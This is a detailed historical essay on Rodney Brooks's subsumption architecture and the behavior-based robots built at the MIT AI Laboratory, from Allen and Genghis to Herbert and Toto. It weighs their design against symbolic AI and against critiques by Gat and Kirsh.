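# Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture and behavior-based robots at the MIT AI Laboratory

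## Allen, the first robot controlled in layers

The subsumption architecture is a method of controlling robots that Rodney Brooks devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985. The robot's controller consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and adds a simple competence, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering about. No central program works out what the robot should do. The builders get the bottom layer working first, then add further layers that can override some of its signals. Brooks and his group at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a series of robots this way, and the wider approach became known as behavior-based robotics. Brooks also concluded from the robots that AI research had been wrong to begin with reasoning, a broader claim that met resistance from the start.

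Brooks was arguing against symbolic AI, which he also calls classical or traditional AI. Its programs hold explicit symbols for things and facts, and they reach conclusions by applying rules to the symbols and searching through the results. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the tradition's boldest claim, the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on a system of symbols. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) illustrates the approach with a classic exercise in which a monkey has to reach some bananas. The program receives the scene as boxes, bananas and the relation of one thing being above another. Someone has therefore already decided which features of the room matter, whereas a robot has to extract them from camera images.

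### Robots that planned before they moved

Researchers who applied symbolic AI to robots mostly arrived at the same scheme, called sense-plan-act, in which the robot senses its surroundings, builds a model of the world, uses the model to plan, and carries out the plan. The best-known example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute ran from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, describes a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera and a rangefinder on top. Its program stored facts about the world as statements in logic, for instance that a certain door was open or that a certain box was in room 2. A planner called STRIPS represented each action with three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts the action makes false, and the facts it makes true. It used these lists to assemble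 a sequence of actions leading to the goal. Another program monitored the execution and replanned when something went wrong, so Shakey did not blindly follow a script, as is commonly thought.

Shakey needed a good deal of help from its surroundings. It operated in half a dozen rooms furnished with large geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that the edges showed up on camera, and a remote mainframe did the computing. Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that "on a very good day" it could make and execute a plan for pushing blocks over several hours. Feigenbaum guesses that the robot traveled less than a kilometer in total.

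Hans Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, could navigate ordinary clutter, but only slowly. Moravec (1983) describes its cycle in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*. The camera slid along a track about half a meter long and took nine pictures. A program picked out 30 or so distinctive patches in the middle picture, found them in the other eight, and used their apparent shifts to work out how far away each one was. It then planned a path around everything it had located, drove the Cart about a meter, and started again with nine new pictures. Each meter took ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-meter course took about five hours. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, the computer performed a million calculations per second.

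*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) later argued that Shakey, the Cart and a French robot called Hilare spent most of their time on perception and model building, and rather little on planning and acting. Their slowness also confined them to static environments. Shakey's experimenters did include a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, but typically only once in a run of many hours. The Cart's runs lasted so long that the shadows moved with the sun, which threw off its estimate of its own position.

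### Brooks in 1984

Brooks, an Australian with a Stanford doctorate, had recently joined the MIT faculty and was working on a similar problem, how a robot should allow for errors in its own movements when it updates a map. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), a profile based on his recollections, places the turning point in December 1984, during a month with his in-laws in Thailand. He spoke no Thai and had little to do but watch insects. Some had perhaps 100,000 neurons, far too few for the mathematics he was asking of his robots, yet they hunted, foraged and dodged his hand. He concluded that they had to be organized differently from his robots.

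The documents show that Brooks changed his mind more slowly than this story suggests. *A Mobile Robot Project* (Brooks, 1985), a working paper from February 1985, set out a plan for a household robot that one might buy at Sears, and much of it is still about maps. Brooks assumed that a robot's turns would typically be off by up to 5 degrees and its distances by up to 5 centimeters plus 5 percent. After one straight run of ten meters, such a robot could be 55 centimeters short or long and nearly 90 centimeters to one side. These errors accumulate with each move, so Brooks proposed dropping global coordinates and storing only the relations between places, each with its margin of error. He wanted vision as the main sense and sonar as a backup. He wrote that robots that made no real attempt to model their environment "will necessarily have limited capabilities".

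The same working paper contains the first account of subsumption. Using an analogy borrowed from his colleague Joel Moses, Brooks compared robot control systems to diamonds ("a single flaw and the whole thing is ruined") and animal brains to balls of mud. In this analogy, evolution kept adding new lumps, which used the partial results of the old lumps and sometimes took over their functions. If one lump failed, a smaller but serviceable ball remained.

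### Dividing a controller by behavior

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986), a journal paper, presented the full design the next year. It starts with how to divide up the control problem. Designers usually divided it by function, with one piece for sensing, the next for turning sensor data into a model, and others for planning, executing the plan and driving the motors. Information passed from each piece to the next. Nobody could run the robot until every piece existed, and a change to one piece tended to force changes in its neighbors.

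Brooks cut by behavior instead, meaning by what an onlooker would see the robot doing. He listed eight levels of competence:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, whether they move or not.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting anything.
- Level 2: explore, by spotting distant places that look reachable and heading for them.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes on it.
- Level 4: notice changes in the parts of the environment that normally stay put.
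- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world in some desired way.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit.

The February list had begun with wandering. Making avoidance a separate level gave the scheme a natural first thing to build. Each level has its own layer of control. The engineers debug the level 0 layer thoroughly and then leave it unchanged. The level 1 layer can read data inside level 0 and inject data of its own, while level 0 keeps running as before.

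Kuipers and colleagues point out that Shakey's software already had four layers, running from motor commands up to the program that supervised the plan. Those were layers of abstraction, and the upper ones called on the lower ones to carry out tasks. In Brooks's design, by contrast, any number of the upper layers can be removed and the remaining ones still form a complete controller for a working robot.

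### Modules, wires and overriding

Each layer is a small network of modules, and each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed list of named states and moves between them according to its inputs. Brooks's modules also had storage for values and a way to time delays, and he later called them augmented finite state machines.

The level 1 module named avoid uses all four kinds of state in Brooks's language: waiting for an event, storing a value, branching on a test and sending a message. It waits until a force and a heading have both arrived, then combines them and stores the result. It tests whether the result is large enough to act on, ignoring any motion that would take less than a second. If the result passes, the module sends a motor command and returns to waiting.

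The modules send messages over wires, but delivery is unreliable. An input holds only the latest message, so a new one overwrites any that hasn't been read, and the sender gets no acknowledgment. Brooks remarked that messages got lost "quite often". This would be ruinous in most software, but here a lost sonar reading matters little because a newer one arrives a moment later. The modules share no memory or clock, so an engineer can add a processor by connecting a few wires.

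A higher layer takes control in one of two ways. In suppression, an extra wire joins the input of a lower module. A message on that wire blocks the usual messages for a set time and goes into the module in their place. In inhibition, the extra wire joins an output, and a message on it blocks whatever the module sends for a set time. These periods were long in the first version, 20 seconds in one of the paper's examples. Later robots used very short periods, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to maintain the block.

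Brooks claimed that this design was robust because a higher layer overrides a lower one only by sending something. If the higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower layer's commands get through again and the robot still behaves sensibly. That seems right for a layer that stops sending, but a faulty layer that keeps sending bad commands would stay in control.

### Allen's wiring

The robot that ran this controller was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, and MIT Technology Review likens it to an upturned trash can on wheels. Brooks named it Allen, after Allen Newell, who had framed the symbol system hypothesis. It had two cameras and a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which time the echo of a sound pulse.

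Six modules make up level 0. Sonar takes the twelve readings, discards invalid ones and produces a map of nearby obstacles centered on the robot. Two modules use the map. Collide checks it for obstacles directly ahead and sends a halt message if there are any. Feelforce treats every detected point as pushing the robot away, with a force that decreases with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. If the total is large enough, runaway sends a heading that points away from the obstacles. Turn rotates the robot to that heading and then hands over to the forward module, which drives the robot ahead and stops it if a halt message arrives. Collide sends halt messages even when the robot is standing still, but they then have no effect.

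Level 1 adds two modules, wander and avoid. Wander produces a new random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines that heading with the total force from feelforce and sends turn a command that suppresses the one from runaway. The halt reflex is unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, one obstacle is 1 meter straight ahead of the robot and another is 2 meters to its right. The first pushes the robot backward with a force of 1. The second is twice as far away, so it pushes the robot left with a quarter of that force, 0.25. With level 0 alone, the sum points backward and slightly left, so the robot turns about 166 degrees and rolls away. If wander adds a forward pull of 2, the net forward force is 2 − 1 = 1 and the leftward force is still 0.25. The robot then heads about 14 degrees left of straight ahead (the angle whose tangent is 0.25), roughly where wander sent it but turned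 away from the obstacles. As the robot moves, its sonar readings change, and so does the sum of the forces.

Brooks reported that a wide range of force laws would work, because the halt reflex stops the robot when the push fails to steer it clear. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), an earlier laboratory memo with the same title as the journal paper, had the force fall off as the fifth power of distance. In the example, that would cut the sideways push to about 0.03 and the swerve to about 2 degrees, so the robot would turn away much later.

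Level 2 gives the robot something like a goal. A module called status reports whether the robot is busy and how far its wheels have turned. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the whenlook module inhibits wander to keep the robot in place and starts a search for a corridor of free space. The pathplan module receives the result as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. It then sends headings to the avoid module, where they suppress the random headings from wander.

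Pathplan's headings may not be followed as sent, because the avoid module bends them around obstacles and the runaway module may push the robot somewhere else altogether. Another module, integrate, therefore adds up the robot's actual movements as measured at the wheels, though neither it nor pathplan can detect a slipping wheel. Pathplan compares the total with the goal and sends a corrected heading, repeating this until the robot is close enough.

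The layers were not quite as independent as the principle suggests. In the memo, Brooks admitted he was unhappy that a level 0 module had an output that nothing used until level 2. In the journal version, the turn module still sends out a busy signal that only the level 2 modules use. So the engineers could leave the bottom layer alone partly because they had already given it the outputs that a later layer would need.

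### What Allen did

In August 1985 the controller had run only in simulation. The simulation included errors of up to 5 percent in each movement and sonar beams that bounced off several walls. By the time of Brooks's 1986 paper, the physical robot had roamed for a few hours in a laboratory and in a room full of computers. With only level 0 running, it moved to a large empty space and stayed there until someone approached. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. With level 1, it set off in a new direction every few seconds. With level 2, it usually picked the most distant point in the room and got there, detouring around people who walked in front of it and squeezing between closely spaced obstacles.

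The robot hit nothing in those hours. Brooks added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly", and that the robot might fail if an obstacle moved fast or the room was very cluttered.

Sometimes a sonar error produced a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen drove toward it until the push of the wall nearly canceled the pull of the goal. (In the units used above, a single obstacle about 0.7 meters away balances a pull of 2.) The sum then fell below the threshold in avoid, which sent no command, and the robot stood still. This is a well-known weakness of steering by adding forces. Allen got out because whenlook responded to the idleness as usual and started a new search for a corridor. No module detected that the goal was unreachable, and nothing in the wiring kept the robot from choosing the same bad goal again. Brooks did not report how often it got stuck or how long it took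 to get free.

Allen reacted to people in real time, while the Cart had needed ten minutes or more per meter, but the layered architecture may not account for all of the difference. The Cart used a camera, whereas Allen used sonar. The stereo vision module meant for level 2 was unfinished, so a sonar-based corridor finder stood in for it. Brooks had explained in *A Mobile Robot Project* that other groups liked sonar because it gives distances directly, in almost real time, on very cheap processors. Allen therefore skipped the step that took up most of the Cart's time, working out distances from camera images. Most of Allen's computing also happened off the robot, on a Lisp machine (a workstation built to run the Lisp programming language) connected by radio, much as Shakey had depended on its mainframe. Brooks did not run a sense-plan-act controller on the same robot with the same sensors,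 which would have shown more clearly how much the layers contributed.

The stronger evidence is that the controller could grow without losing what already worked. Level 0 gave a working robot early on, and levels 1 and 2 added abilities without breaking the existing ones. The robot also coped with moving objects from the first layer up. Brooks observed that earlier projects had generally postponed this problem and ended before addressing it.

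In 1986 Brooks still expected reasoning to be built on top of the layers, and he rejected internal representation only later. The paper's nine starting assumptions include that map making is "of crucial importance" and that a robot must model the world in three dimensions. Levels 3 to 7, none of which Brooks had built, rely on maps, objects and plans.

The design unsettled people who had spent decades on symbolic programs. Two prominent researchers later told Brooks that while he explained Allen at a conference, one had whispered to the other, "Why is this young man throwing his career away?"

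### Tom and Jerry

The modules running on the Lisp machine were simple, but some used Lisp functions to do the geometry. In the memo, Brooks called this the "bug" in the idea that one could extend the controller just by adding tiny processors. He believed that simple circuits could replace the functions, and this was tested with two toy cars, Tom and Jerry.

Each car had three infrared sensors at the front and one at the rear, and each sensor gave a single bit indicating whether something was within its set distance. Brooks describes three layers. The lowest combined repulsion from obstacles with a halt reflex, as on Allen, and added active braking because the cars were fast relative to the range of their sensors. The second made the cars wander. The third detected moving objects and steered toward them, suppressing the wandering while it did so. Because the halt reflex still worked, a car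 would chase its target and stop just short of it, even though no module contained a rule for following at a distance.

Every data path was one bit wide. The group compiled the program into logic gates by hand. All three layers fitted on one programmable chip with 256 gates, which could run at a few hundred cycles per second.

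## Genghis, a six-legged robot that walks without a central plan

Allen and the toy cars ran on wheels, so their layers conflicted only over which way to turn and whether to stop. Walking is harder because a dozen motors have to move in a workable order or the robot falls over. Genghis, a six-legged robot the group built in 1988, has no module that calculates where to put any of its legs.

Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes Genghis, a robot about 35 cm long that weighs about 1 kg. Each leg is rigid and has two model-airplane motors at the shoulder, one to swing it back and forth and one to raise and lower it. Four 8-bit processors run the whole program on board, with about 1 KB of working memory and 10 KB of program memory. Each motor's electronics give a crude force reading, usable only while the leg is not moving in the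 direction that motor controls. Genghis also has two whiskers in front, two inclinometers that measure pitch (tilt from front to back) and roll (tilt from side to side), and six forward-facing infrared sensors that detect moving people. Two people did most of the building and debugging. Brooks and Flynn (1989), in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, report that the robot was finished twelve weeks after the first idea.

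### Eight steps from standing to following

Brooks built Genghis's controller from the same kind of modules he had used in Allen. He added them in eight steps, and the robot worked after each one.

| Step | What it adds | New modules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stand up | Holds every motor at a set position | 2 per leg | 12 |
| 2. Simple walk | Walks, with no sensing | 3 per leg, 2 shared | 32 |
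| 3. Force balancing | Eases off a leg that meets too much resistance on the way down | 2 per leg | 44 |
| 4. Leg lifting | Lifts a leg higher on the step after it hits something | 1 per leg | 50 |
| 5. Whiskers | Lifts a front leg higher after its whisker touches something | 1 per whisker | 52 |
| 6. Pitch stabilization | Stops heavily loaded legs from giving way on a steep tilt | 2 | 54 |
| 7. Prowling | Walks only when something moves nearby | 2 | 56 |
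| 8. Steered prowling | Turns toward the movement | 1 | 57 |

In the second step, each leg gets a module called "leg down", which lowers the leg whenever it is up. All six legs share a module called "alpha balance". It adds up their swing angles, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and keeps moving the legs slightly in whichever direction brings the sum back to zero.

A step begins when the other shared module, walk, sends a trigger message to a leg. The leg's up-leg trigger module suppresses the order from leg down, and the leg rises. While the leg is up, another local module, alpha advance, swings it forward and suppresses the messages to it from alpha balance. The forward swing makes the sum of the angles positive, so alpha balance moves the other legs back, which pushes the body forward because their feet are on the ground. The order from leg down then gets through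 again, and the leg comes down.

As an invented example, suppose a leg swings 20 degrees forward. Alpha balance restores the sum of the leg angles to zero by moving each of the other five legs 4 degrees back. Once all six legs have swung forward, each has moved forward 20 degrees once and back 4 degrees five times. The legs are back at their starting angles and the robot has moved forward, although no module is dedicated to pushing it forward.

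The walk module sets the order in which the legs step. Brooks wrote two versions, both with a cycle of 2.4 seconds. One produces the alternating tripod, a gait known from insects, by triggering three legs together and the other three 1.2 seconds later. The other produces a ripple by triggering a different leg every 0.4 seconds, from back to front. With the same 20-degree swing, the tripod is faster because the feet on the ground push back 20 degrees twice per cycle, for a total of 40 degrees, while in the ripple they push back 4 degrees six times, for a total of 24.

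At this stage the robot walks without sensor feedback. The alpha balance machine adds up the last commanded leg positions, which may differ from the actual ones, and the walk machine sends its triggers at timed intervals.

### Overrides that expire

Genghis was among the later robots that replaced Allen's long overrides with short ones. Connell (1988), in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller*, explained that long overrides can block commands unnecessarily. A higher module might send one command and block the wire for several seconds, although the robot finishes the action much sooner. If a lower module sends its own command during the remaining time, the robot never carries it out, because the module sends it only once. Connell had modules repeat their commands continuously and let an override last only while the higher module's messages kept coming, a rule he called "use it or lose it".

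On Genghis, each module's clock ticks about every 0.04 seconds, and a module can send at most one message per tick. Each overriding message blocks the lower module's messages on that wire for two ticks. A module that sends an overriding message every tick therefore keeps control of the wire, even though the clocks are not synchronized. If it stops sending, the lower module regains control within about 0.08 seconds.

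### Rough ground

With simple walking alone, Genghis pitches and rolls heavily on uneven ground. A leg that comes down on an obstacle keeps pushing toward its set position, which tips the body and strains the motor. The force balancing behavior detects the strain and raises the leg a little. When an obstacle blocks a leg's forward swing, the leg lifting behavior makes the leg step higher, but only for one step because high steps slow the robot down.

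Force balancing made steep tilts worse. When the robot tilts steeply, either the front or the rear legs carry most of the weight, and the force modules on those legs respond to the load by raising them, so the body sags further at that end. To counter this, Brooks's sixth step added two modules that inhibit the force response in the affected legs.

To measure the improvement, Brooks had the robot walk over a single obstacle 5 cm high and recorded its inclinometer readings for 12 seconds. The standard deviation of the pitch readings (how widely they spread around their average) was 3.592 with simple walking, 2.325 with force balancing and 1.921 with pitch stabilization. For roll, it was 0.624 with simple walking, 0.451 with force balancing and 0.458 with pitch stabilization.

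Pitch varied about 47 percent less by the end. An improvement would be expected from the design, but I would not read much into its size or use it to compare controllers.

Twelve seconds is only five gait cycles, and Brooks gives one figure per controller without saying how many runs it is based on. The 4-bit inclinometers covered about 35 degrees, so each sensor step was about 2 degrees. Brooks does not state the units of his results, but whether they are degrees or sensor steps, the change in roll is a small fraction of one step. Leg lifting and whiskers were also added between the last two pitch measurements and, if they were running, may account for some of the final improvement.

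The last three modules make the robot follow people. One of them detects movement in the infrared readings. The prowl module normally blocks the walk module's triggers and lets them through briefly after a movement, so Genghis stands still until someone passes. The steer module then shortens the backward swing of the legs on the side of the movement. Those legs push less than those on the other side, so the robot turns toward the person. It could keep up with someone walking slowly.

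### How decentralized Genghis was

A few modules in Genghis's network exercise central control, and Brooks's own wiring diagram marks them, so the abstract of his paper overstates the case when it calls the networks "completely decentralized". Simple walking needs 32 modules. Thirty of these are each local to a single leg, and the other two, walk and alpha balance, coordinate all six legs. In the full network of 57, Brooks and Flynn count five modules with a central role: walk, alpha balance, steer, and the two responsible for prowling.

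Counting modules also understates the importance of the central ones. The legs need the walk module to lift and the alpha balance module to move back after swinging forward. Ferrell, in *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, a master's thesis about Genghis's successor Hannibal, calls the walking controller only partially distributed. Genghis needed a new walk module for a new gait, whereas Hannibal changed gait within one network when the time its feet spent on the ground changed.

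At least one robot walked under distributed control before Genghis. Ferrell describes a hydraulic six-legged machine that Marc Donner programmed in the early 1980s, in which each leg exchanged signals only with its neighbors. A swinging leg made the legs next to it less likely to lift, and a leg that had just landed made the one in front more likely to lift. The machine could still walk with a middle leg removed.

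Genghis has no model of its own body or of the ground. Brooks pointed out in 1990 that no part of the network keeps track of the robot's position and posture, and that different parts of the network control even the two motors of a single leg. The Ambler, a robot built at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s, took the opposite approach. According to Ferrell, it mapped the terrain with a range finder, scored possible footholds on a 10 cm grid, and planned a path for each leg before moving it. Genghis puts each foot down without choosing a foothold and reacts to the result.

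This design has drawbacks. When a front leg cannot clear a tall obstacle, the other legs keep walking and push it into the obstacle repeatedly. Genghis cannot sense a drop, so it falls into holes and walks off ledges. Hannibal's designers dealt with such problems by adding communication between the legs, still without a central planner. A leg that hit an obstacle could make the other legs pause and the supporting legs raise the body.

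Genghis's small size also helped. Brooks and Flynn acknowledged that a larger robot would have been harder to make walk well. Halving every length of a robot cuts its weight to an eighth but the cross section of its parts only to a quarter, so the smaller robot is twice as strong for its weight. It also has less far to fall. The Ambler, which stood about 18 feet tall and weighed about 2,500 kg, had to place each foot carefully. Brooks believed that Genghis could walk over rough ground because its control was distributed, but he did not compare it with a centrally controlled robot of the same size.

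### What emerged and what Brooks designed

Brooks used "emergent" in a fairly modest sense, to mean that the robot as a whole does something no single module specifies. Walking forward is emergent because it results from lifting, swinging and balancing. Following a person is also emergent, because the leg modules receive only a changed swing limit and nothing in the network represents a person.

Brooks built the network by hand, in stages, and chose each reflex with walking in mind. The word "evolved" in the paper's title refers to this staged construction. He reported that no addition required changing the existing structure. As on Allen, this depended partly on having the right connections available. For instance, the up-leg trigger module held the step height in a register that was constant at first, and the leg lifting module later wrote new values into it.

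The sagging on steep tilts shows that unwanted behavior can emerge in the same way. Each leg did what its force modules were designed to do, but together the legs made the tilt worse. Brooks conceded in 1990 that nothing guarantees in advance that simple behaviors will combine well, and that designers have to rely on care and on expectations they cannot prove.

Brooks also offered Genghis as evidence in a debate among biologists about how much walking depends on central control. The robot shows that six legs can walk with very little of it. Whether insects walk that way has to be tested on insects, and later evidence from such experiments favors Brooks's side. Schmitz, Dean and colleagues (2001), in *A Biologically Inspired Controller for Hexapod Walking*, concluded that stick insects owe their adaptability mainly to extremely decentralized control of their legs.

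Genghis later learned the order of its steps from experience, instead of following the order Brooks had written into the walk module. *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990) describes a method in which each behavior learns when to become active by finding the conditions that make positive feedback most likely and negative feedback least likely. Using feedback from a wheel attached to its rear, Genghis learned to coordinate its legs and walk forward in a tripod gait. People still supplied the behaviors and decided what counted as positive or negative feedback.

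The method did not transfer easily to four-legged robots. Taylor, in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, tried it in simulation and found that the robot could not learn to avoid all falls. Six legs make the problem easier because a robot can lift three and still stand on the other three. With four, it can lift only one at a time and must keep its weight over the triangle formed by the rest.

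### Small robots for other planets

Genghis began as a response to a workshop on miniature spacecraft at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Brooks and Flynn later proposed sending many robots of 1 to 2 kg to explore the solar system. Much of the cost of a planetary rover comes from its launch weight and from building a single vehicle by hand. Small rovers would weigh less and could be mass-produced, and a mission could survive the loss of several. They would also run without instructions from Earth, which take minutes or hours to arrive, and would need less communications equipment and a smaller ground crew.

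The proposals ranged from a large rover carrying a few disposable ones to a group of about a hundred that would pile up lunar soil for radiation shielding years before astronauts arrived. The most speculative involved "gnat robots", each built on a single chip. Millions of them might hop around a planet on solar power and signal to an orbiter by uncovering tiny reflectors when they found a particular chemical.

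The case for sending many robots is strong if they fail independently. If each had a 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of ten survived would be 99.9 percent. But identical robots share design flaws, so a fault that disabled one on arrival might disable them all.

The laboratory built Hannibal to study the control of such rovers. It weighed about 6 pounds, somewhat above the proposed range, and had more than 100 sensors. Ferrell tested it on a simulated lunar surface and on Mars-like ground in Death Valley, where it managed obstacles and slopes within its physical limits. However, a sensor failed about once every two weeks, and a motor or its mounting failed about once every three months. Much of Ferrell's thesis is therefore about detecting such failures and continuing to walk despite them, for instance by changing gait after losing a leg.

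## Herbert, Toto and the claim that intelligence needs no representation

When Brooks published Allen's design in 1986, he expected later layers to hold maps and models of objects. Within a year he had written *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), which argues that most of an intelligent system could do without them. The paper, which did not appear in a journal until 1991, draws one conclusion from the robots and adds one hypothesis.

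Brooks's conclusion is that at simple levels of intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way, and a robot does better to sense the world directly. His much broader hypothesis is that representation, meaning internal states that stand for things in the world, is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". Allen and its relatives could support the conclusion, but the hypothesis concerned systems that nobody had built. The phrase "bulkiest parts" also leaves open how much of an intelligent system might still need representation.

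Brooks also summed up the conclusion in a slogan, "the world is its own best model". He wrote in 1990 that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the trick is to sense the right things often enough. A robot that just looks where it is going has no stored map to correct when someone moves a chair.

### The complaint about abstraction

Brooks thought that symbolic AI researchers made their problems easy by doing the hard part themselves before the program started. In one of his examples, a program might hold just two facts about chairs, that a person can sit on them and can stand on them. Those facts are enough for the monkey and bananas exercise, with a person in place of the monkey. But real chairs vary in shape, size, strength and material, and anyone looking at a photograph of the room has to find the chair in it first. Because the researchers had already identified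 the chair, the program only had to search possible sequences of actions.

Brooks thought that reducing the scene to a few symbols was the part that required intelligence. He did not expect computer vision researchers to automate this step with a general program that turns images into lists of objects, because the right description depends on the task. The description used in the exercise would not help a robot that has to tell whether the bananas are rotten.

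Brooks made a similar point about MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had a ruptured aorta and was losing a pint of blood a minute, it would look for a bacterial cause. Its rules linked symptoms to bacteria, and it had no model of the human body. MYCIN seemed expert because doctors consulted it only about suitable patients.

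The complaint is strong against programs that work on descriptions prepared by people, but it does not rule out a robot that makes its own descriptions and plans with them, as Shakey did in its painted rooms. To reject that option too, Brooks needed a robot that could act with apparent purpose without producing any description.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert was the most ambitious attempt. Brooks named it after Herbert Simon, and Jonathan Connell programmed it to wander the office area, collect empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back.

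Herbert had 24 slow 8-bit processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding nearby obstacles, and an arm with simple sensors on its hand. A laser scanner measured distances up to about 12 feet ahead, producing an image of 256 by 32 readings every second. Four of the processors worked on these images, and each could execute about 30 instructions per reading. Together they could execute roughly a million instructions a second, close to the speed of the computer that controlled the far slower Stanford Cart. Like Allen with its sonar, Herbert benefited greatly from a sensor that measured distance directly.

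The processors' serial links were so slow that a shared model of the surroundings was impractical. Each link could carry at most ten 24-bit messages a second. Even with three distance readings packed into each message, sending one depth image over a link would have taken four and a half minutes.

Connell's thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes Herbert's controller, which had more than 40 behaviors. On Allen, higher layers read and altered signals inside lower ones, but Herbert's behavior modules sent each other no signals. Each module took its input from sensors and put out commands, and an arbitration network determined which reached the motors.

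A retrieval was meant to go as follows. The module that recognized can-like shapes in the laser data drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can. The arm's modules monitored the rotation of the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped, without a signal from the module that had been driving. Fifteen arm behaviors then searched for the can with the hand's sensors and brought the two fingers to either side of it. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close. The arm retracted, and the robot found its way home with a compass and its proximity sensors.

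Herbert used its stationary wheels as the signal to reach for a can, where a conventional program would use a variable to record that the robot had found one. One benefit, Brooks pointed out, was that the robot needed no internal expectations about what would happen next. If someone put a can in its hand, the hand would close and the arm retract as usual, even without a search. The arm also adapted to a wide variety of cluttered desks.

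The weakness is that the same physical state can have several causes. Wheels may stop because the robot has reached a can or because something is in the way, and a module that monitors only the wheels cannot distinguish the two. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a review of robot controllers, quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried having behaviors communicate through the world. Hartley found that this helped in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts.

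Herbert was "very unreliable," according to Gat, who found no record of it ever retrieving a can without a fault. Brooks's summary is compatible with this, since he credits Connell with demonstrating the task's components (obstacle avoidance, wall following, can recognition and the arm behaviors) but gives no success rate for the whole task.

Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb. Tooth and a later outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their controllers also had layers, but the upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Gat designed a rival architecture and so had a stake in the comparison, but he acknowledges that Herbert's task was much harder because the robot had to find its cans by laser vision.

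Even so, Herbert's failures are poor evidence that it needed a model of the world. Tooth had about 4,000 bytes of memory in total, which left little room for such a model. Comparing the two robots gives stronger evidence against Brooks's way of connecting modules than against his view of representation.

Gat objects more directly to the slogan. A robot can consult the world only through its sensors, which sometimes give false readings. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so the wall seems to vanish, and a robot with no memory may then drive into it. A robot that remembered detecting the wall a moment earlier could reasonably assume it was still there. Stored information goes out of date, but for something as stable as a wall, it may be more accurate than the latest reading.

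### Toto's map

Brooks's claim is harder to defend for a robot that has to go somewhere it cannot currently see, because it cannot sense the part of the world it needs to consult. Maja Mataric's robot Toto could reach such places. It had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and a compass, and it built a map as it explored.

Toto's lowest behaviors made it wander without collisions and follow walls and corridors. Further behaviors used the sensor readings to recognize types of landmark, such as a wall, a corridor or a cluttered area. A set of identical modules sat above these, all unassigned at first. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, a free module became the module for that place. If two landmarks were next to each other, a link between their modules became active. The resulting network had the same layout as the part of the building Toto had explored.

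Each place module was a small program that ran all the time. It became more active when the evidence suggested that Toto was at the module's landmark, so the most active module indicated the robot's position.

To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed buttons on a small panel. The destination's module then started a signal that spread from neighbor to neighbor through the network. Suppose a corridor leads to a wall, the wall to a cluttered corner, and the corner to a second corridor, which is the goal. The signal spreads from the second corridor through the corner and the wall to the first corridor, where Toto is. It arrives from the wall's module, so Toto should head for the wall. At the wall, the signal comes from the corner, so Toto should go to the corner next, and no module holds the whole route. The signal keeps spreading during the trip, so if Toto ends up somewhere unexpected, the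 module for that place can direct it from there.

Mataric improved Toto's map in stages by adding behaviors. The first gave Toto expectations about which landmark should come next, based on what it had just passed, and let it recover after getting lost. The second roughly estimated its position by adding up compass headings over time, which made similar landmarks easier to tell apart. Brooks had praised Herbert for needing no expectations, but Toto became more capable when Mataric added them. Herbert's next step depended on what was in front of it, but two corridors could give Toto the same sonar readings, and only its recent history distinguished them.

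Toto had representations. Its place modules stood for particular places even when the robot was elsewhere, and the robot used them to reach destinations beyond the range of its sensors. Brooks acknowledged this, writing that Toto had a map and a sense of where it was on the map, and he called what the network contained "representations". If the claim were that robots can do without any representation, Toto would be a counterexample.

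The remaining claim is about how to organize representations. Shakey kept facts about the world in a central store, and a separate planner used them to decide what to do. In Toto, the modules that made up the map also found the routes, and there was no central store. The earlier layers kept running and handled obstacles. This is a useful alternative to the symbolic design, but "no central representation" is a much weaker claim than the title of Brooks's paper, "Intelligence without representation."

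### Kirsh's reply

Directly after Brooks's paper, the journal printed a long reply by David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) argued that "representation" was the wrong word for what Brooks's robots did without. He observed that the robots were full of wires carrying messages that varied with things in the world, such as the edge of an object. If a signal represents whatever it varies with, Brooks was already using representations everywhere.

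Kirsh therefore took the real target to be concepts. On this account, a creature has a concept if it can pick out something that different situations have in common and combine it freely with its other concepts. Someone with the concept of red understands that both an apple and paint can be red, and can consider whether an object is red without looking at it. Concepts also let a person recognize someone in the street as the person they met last week.

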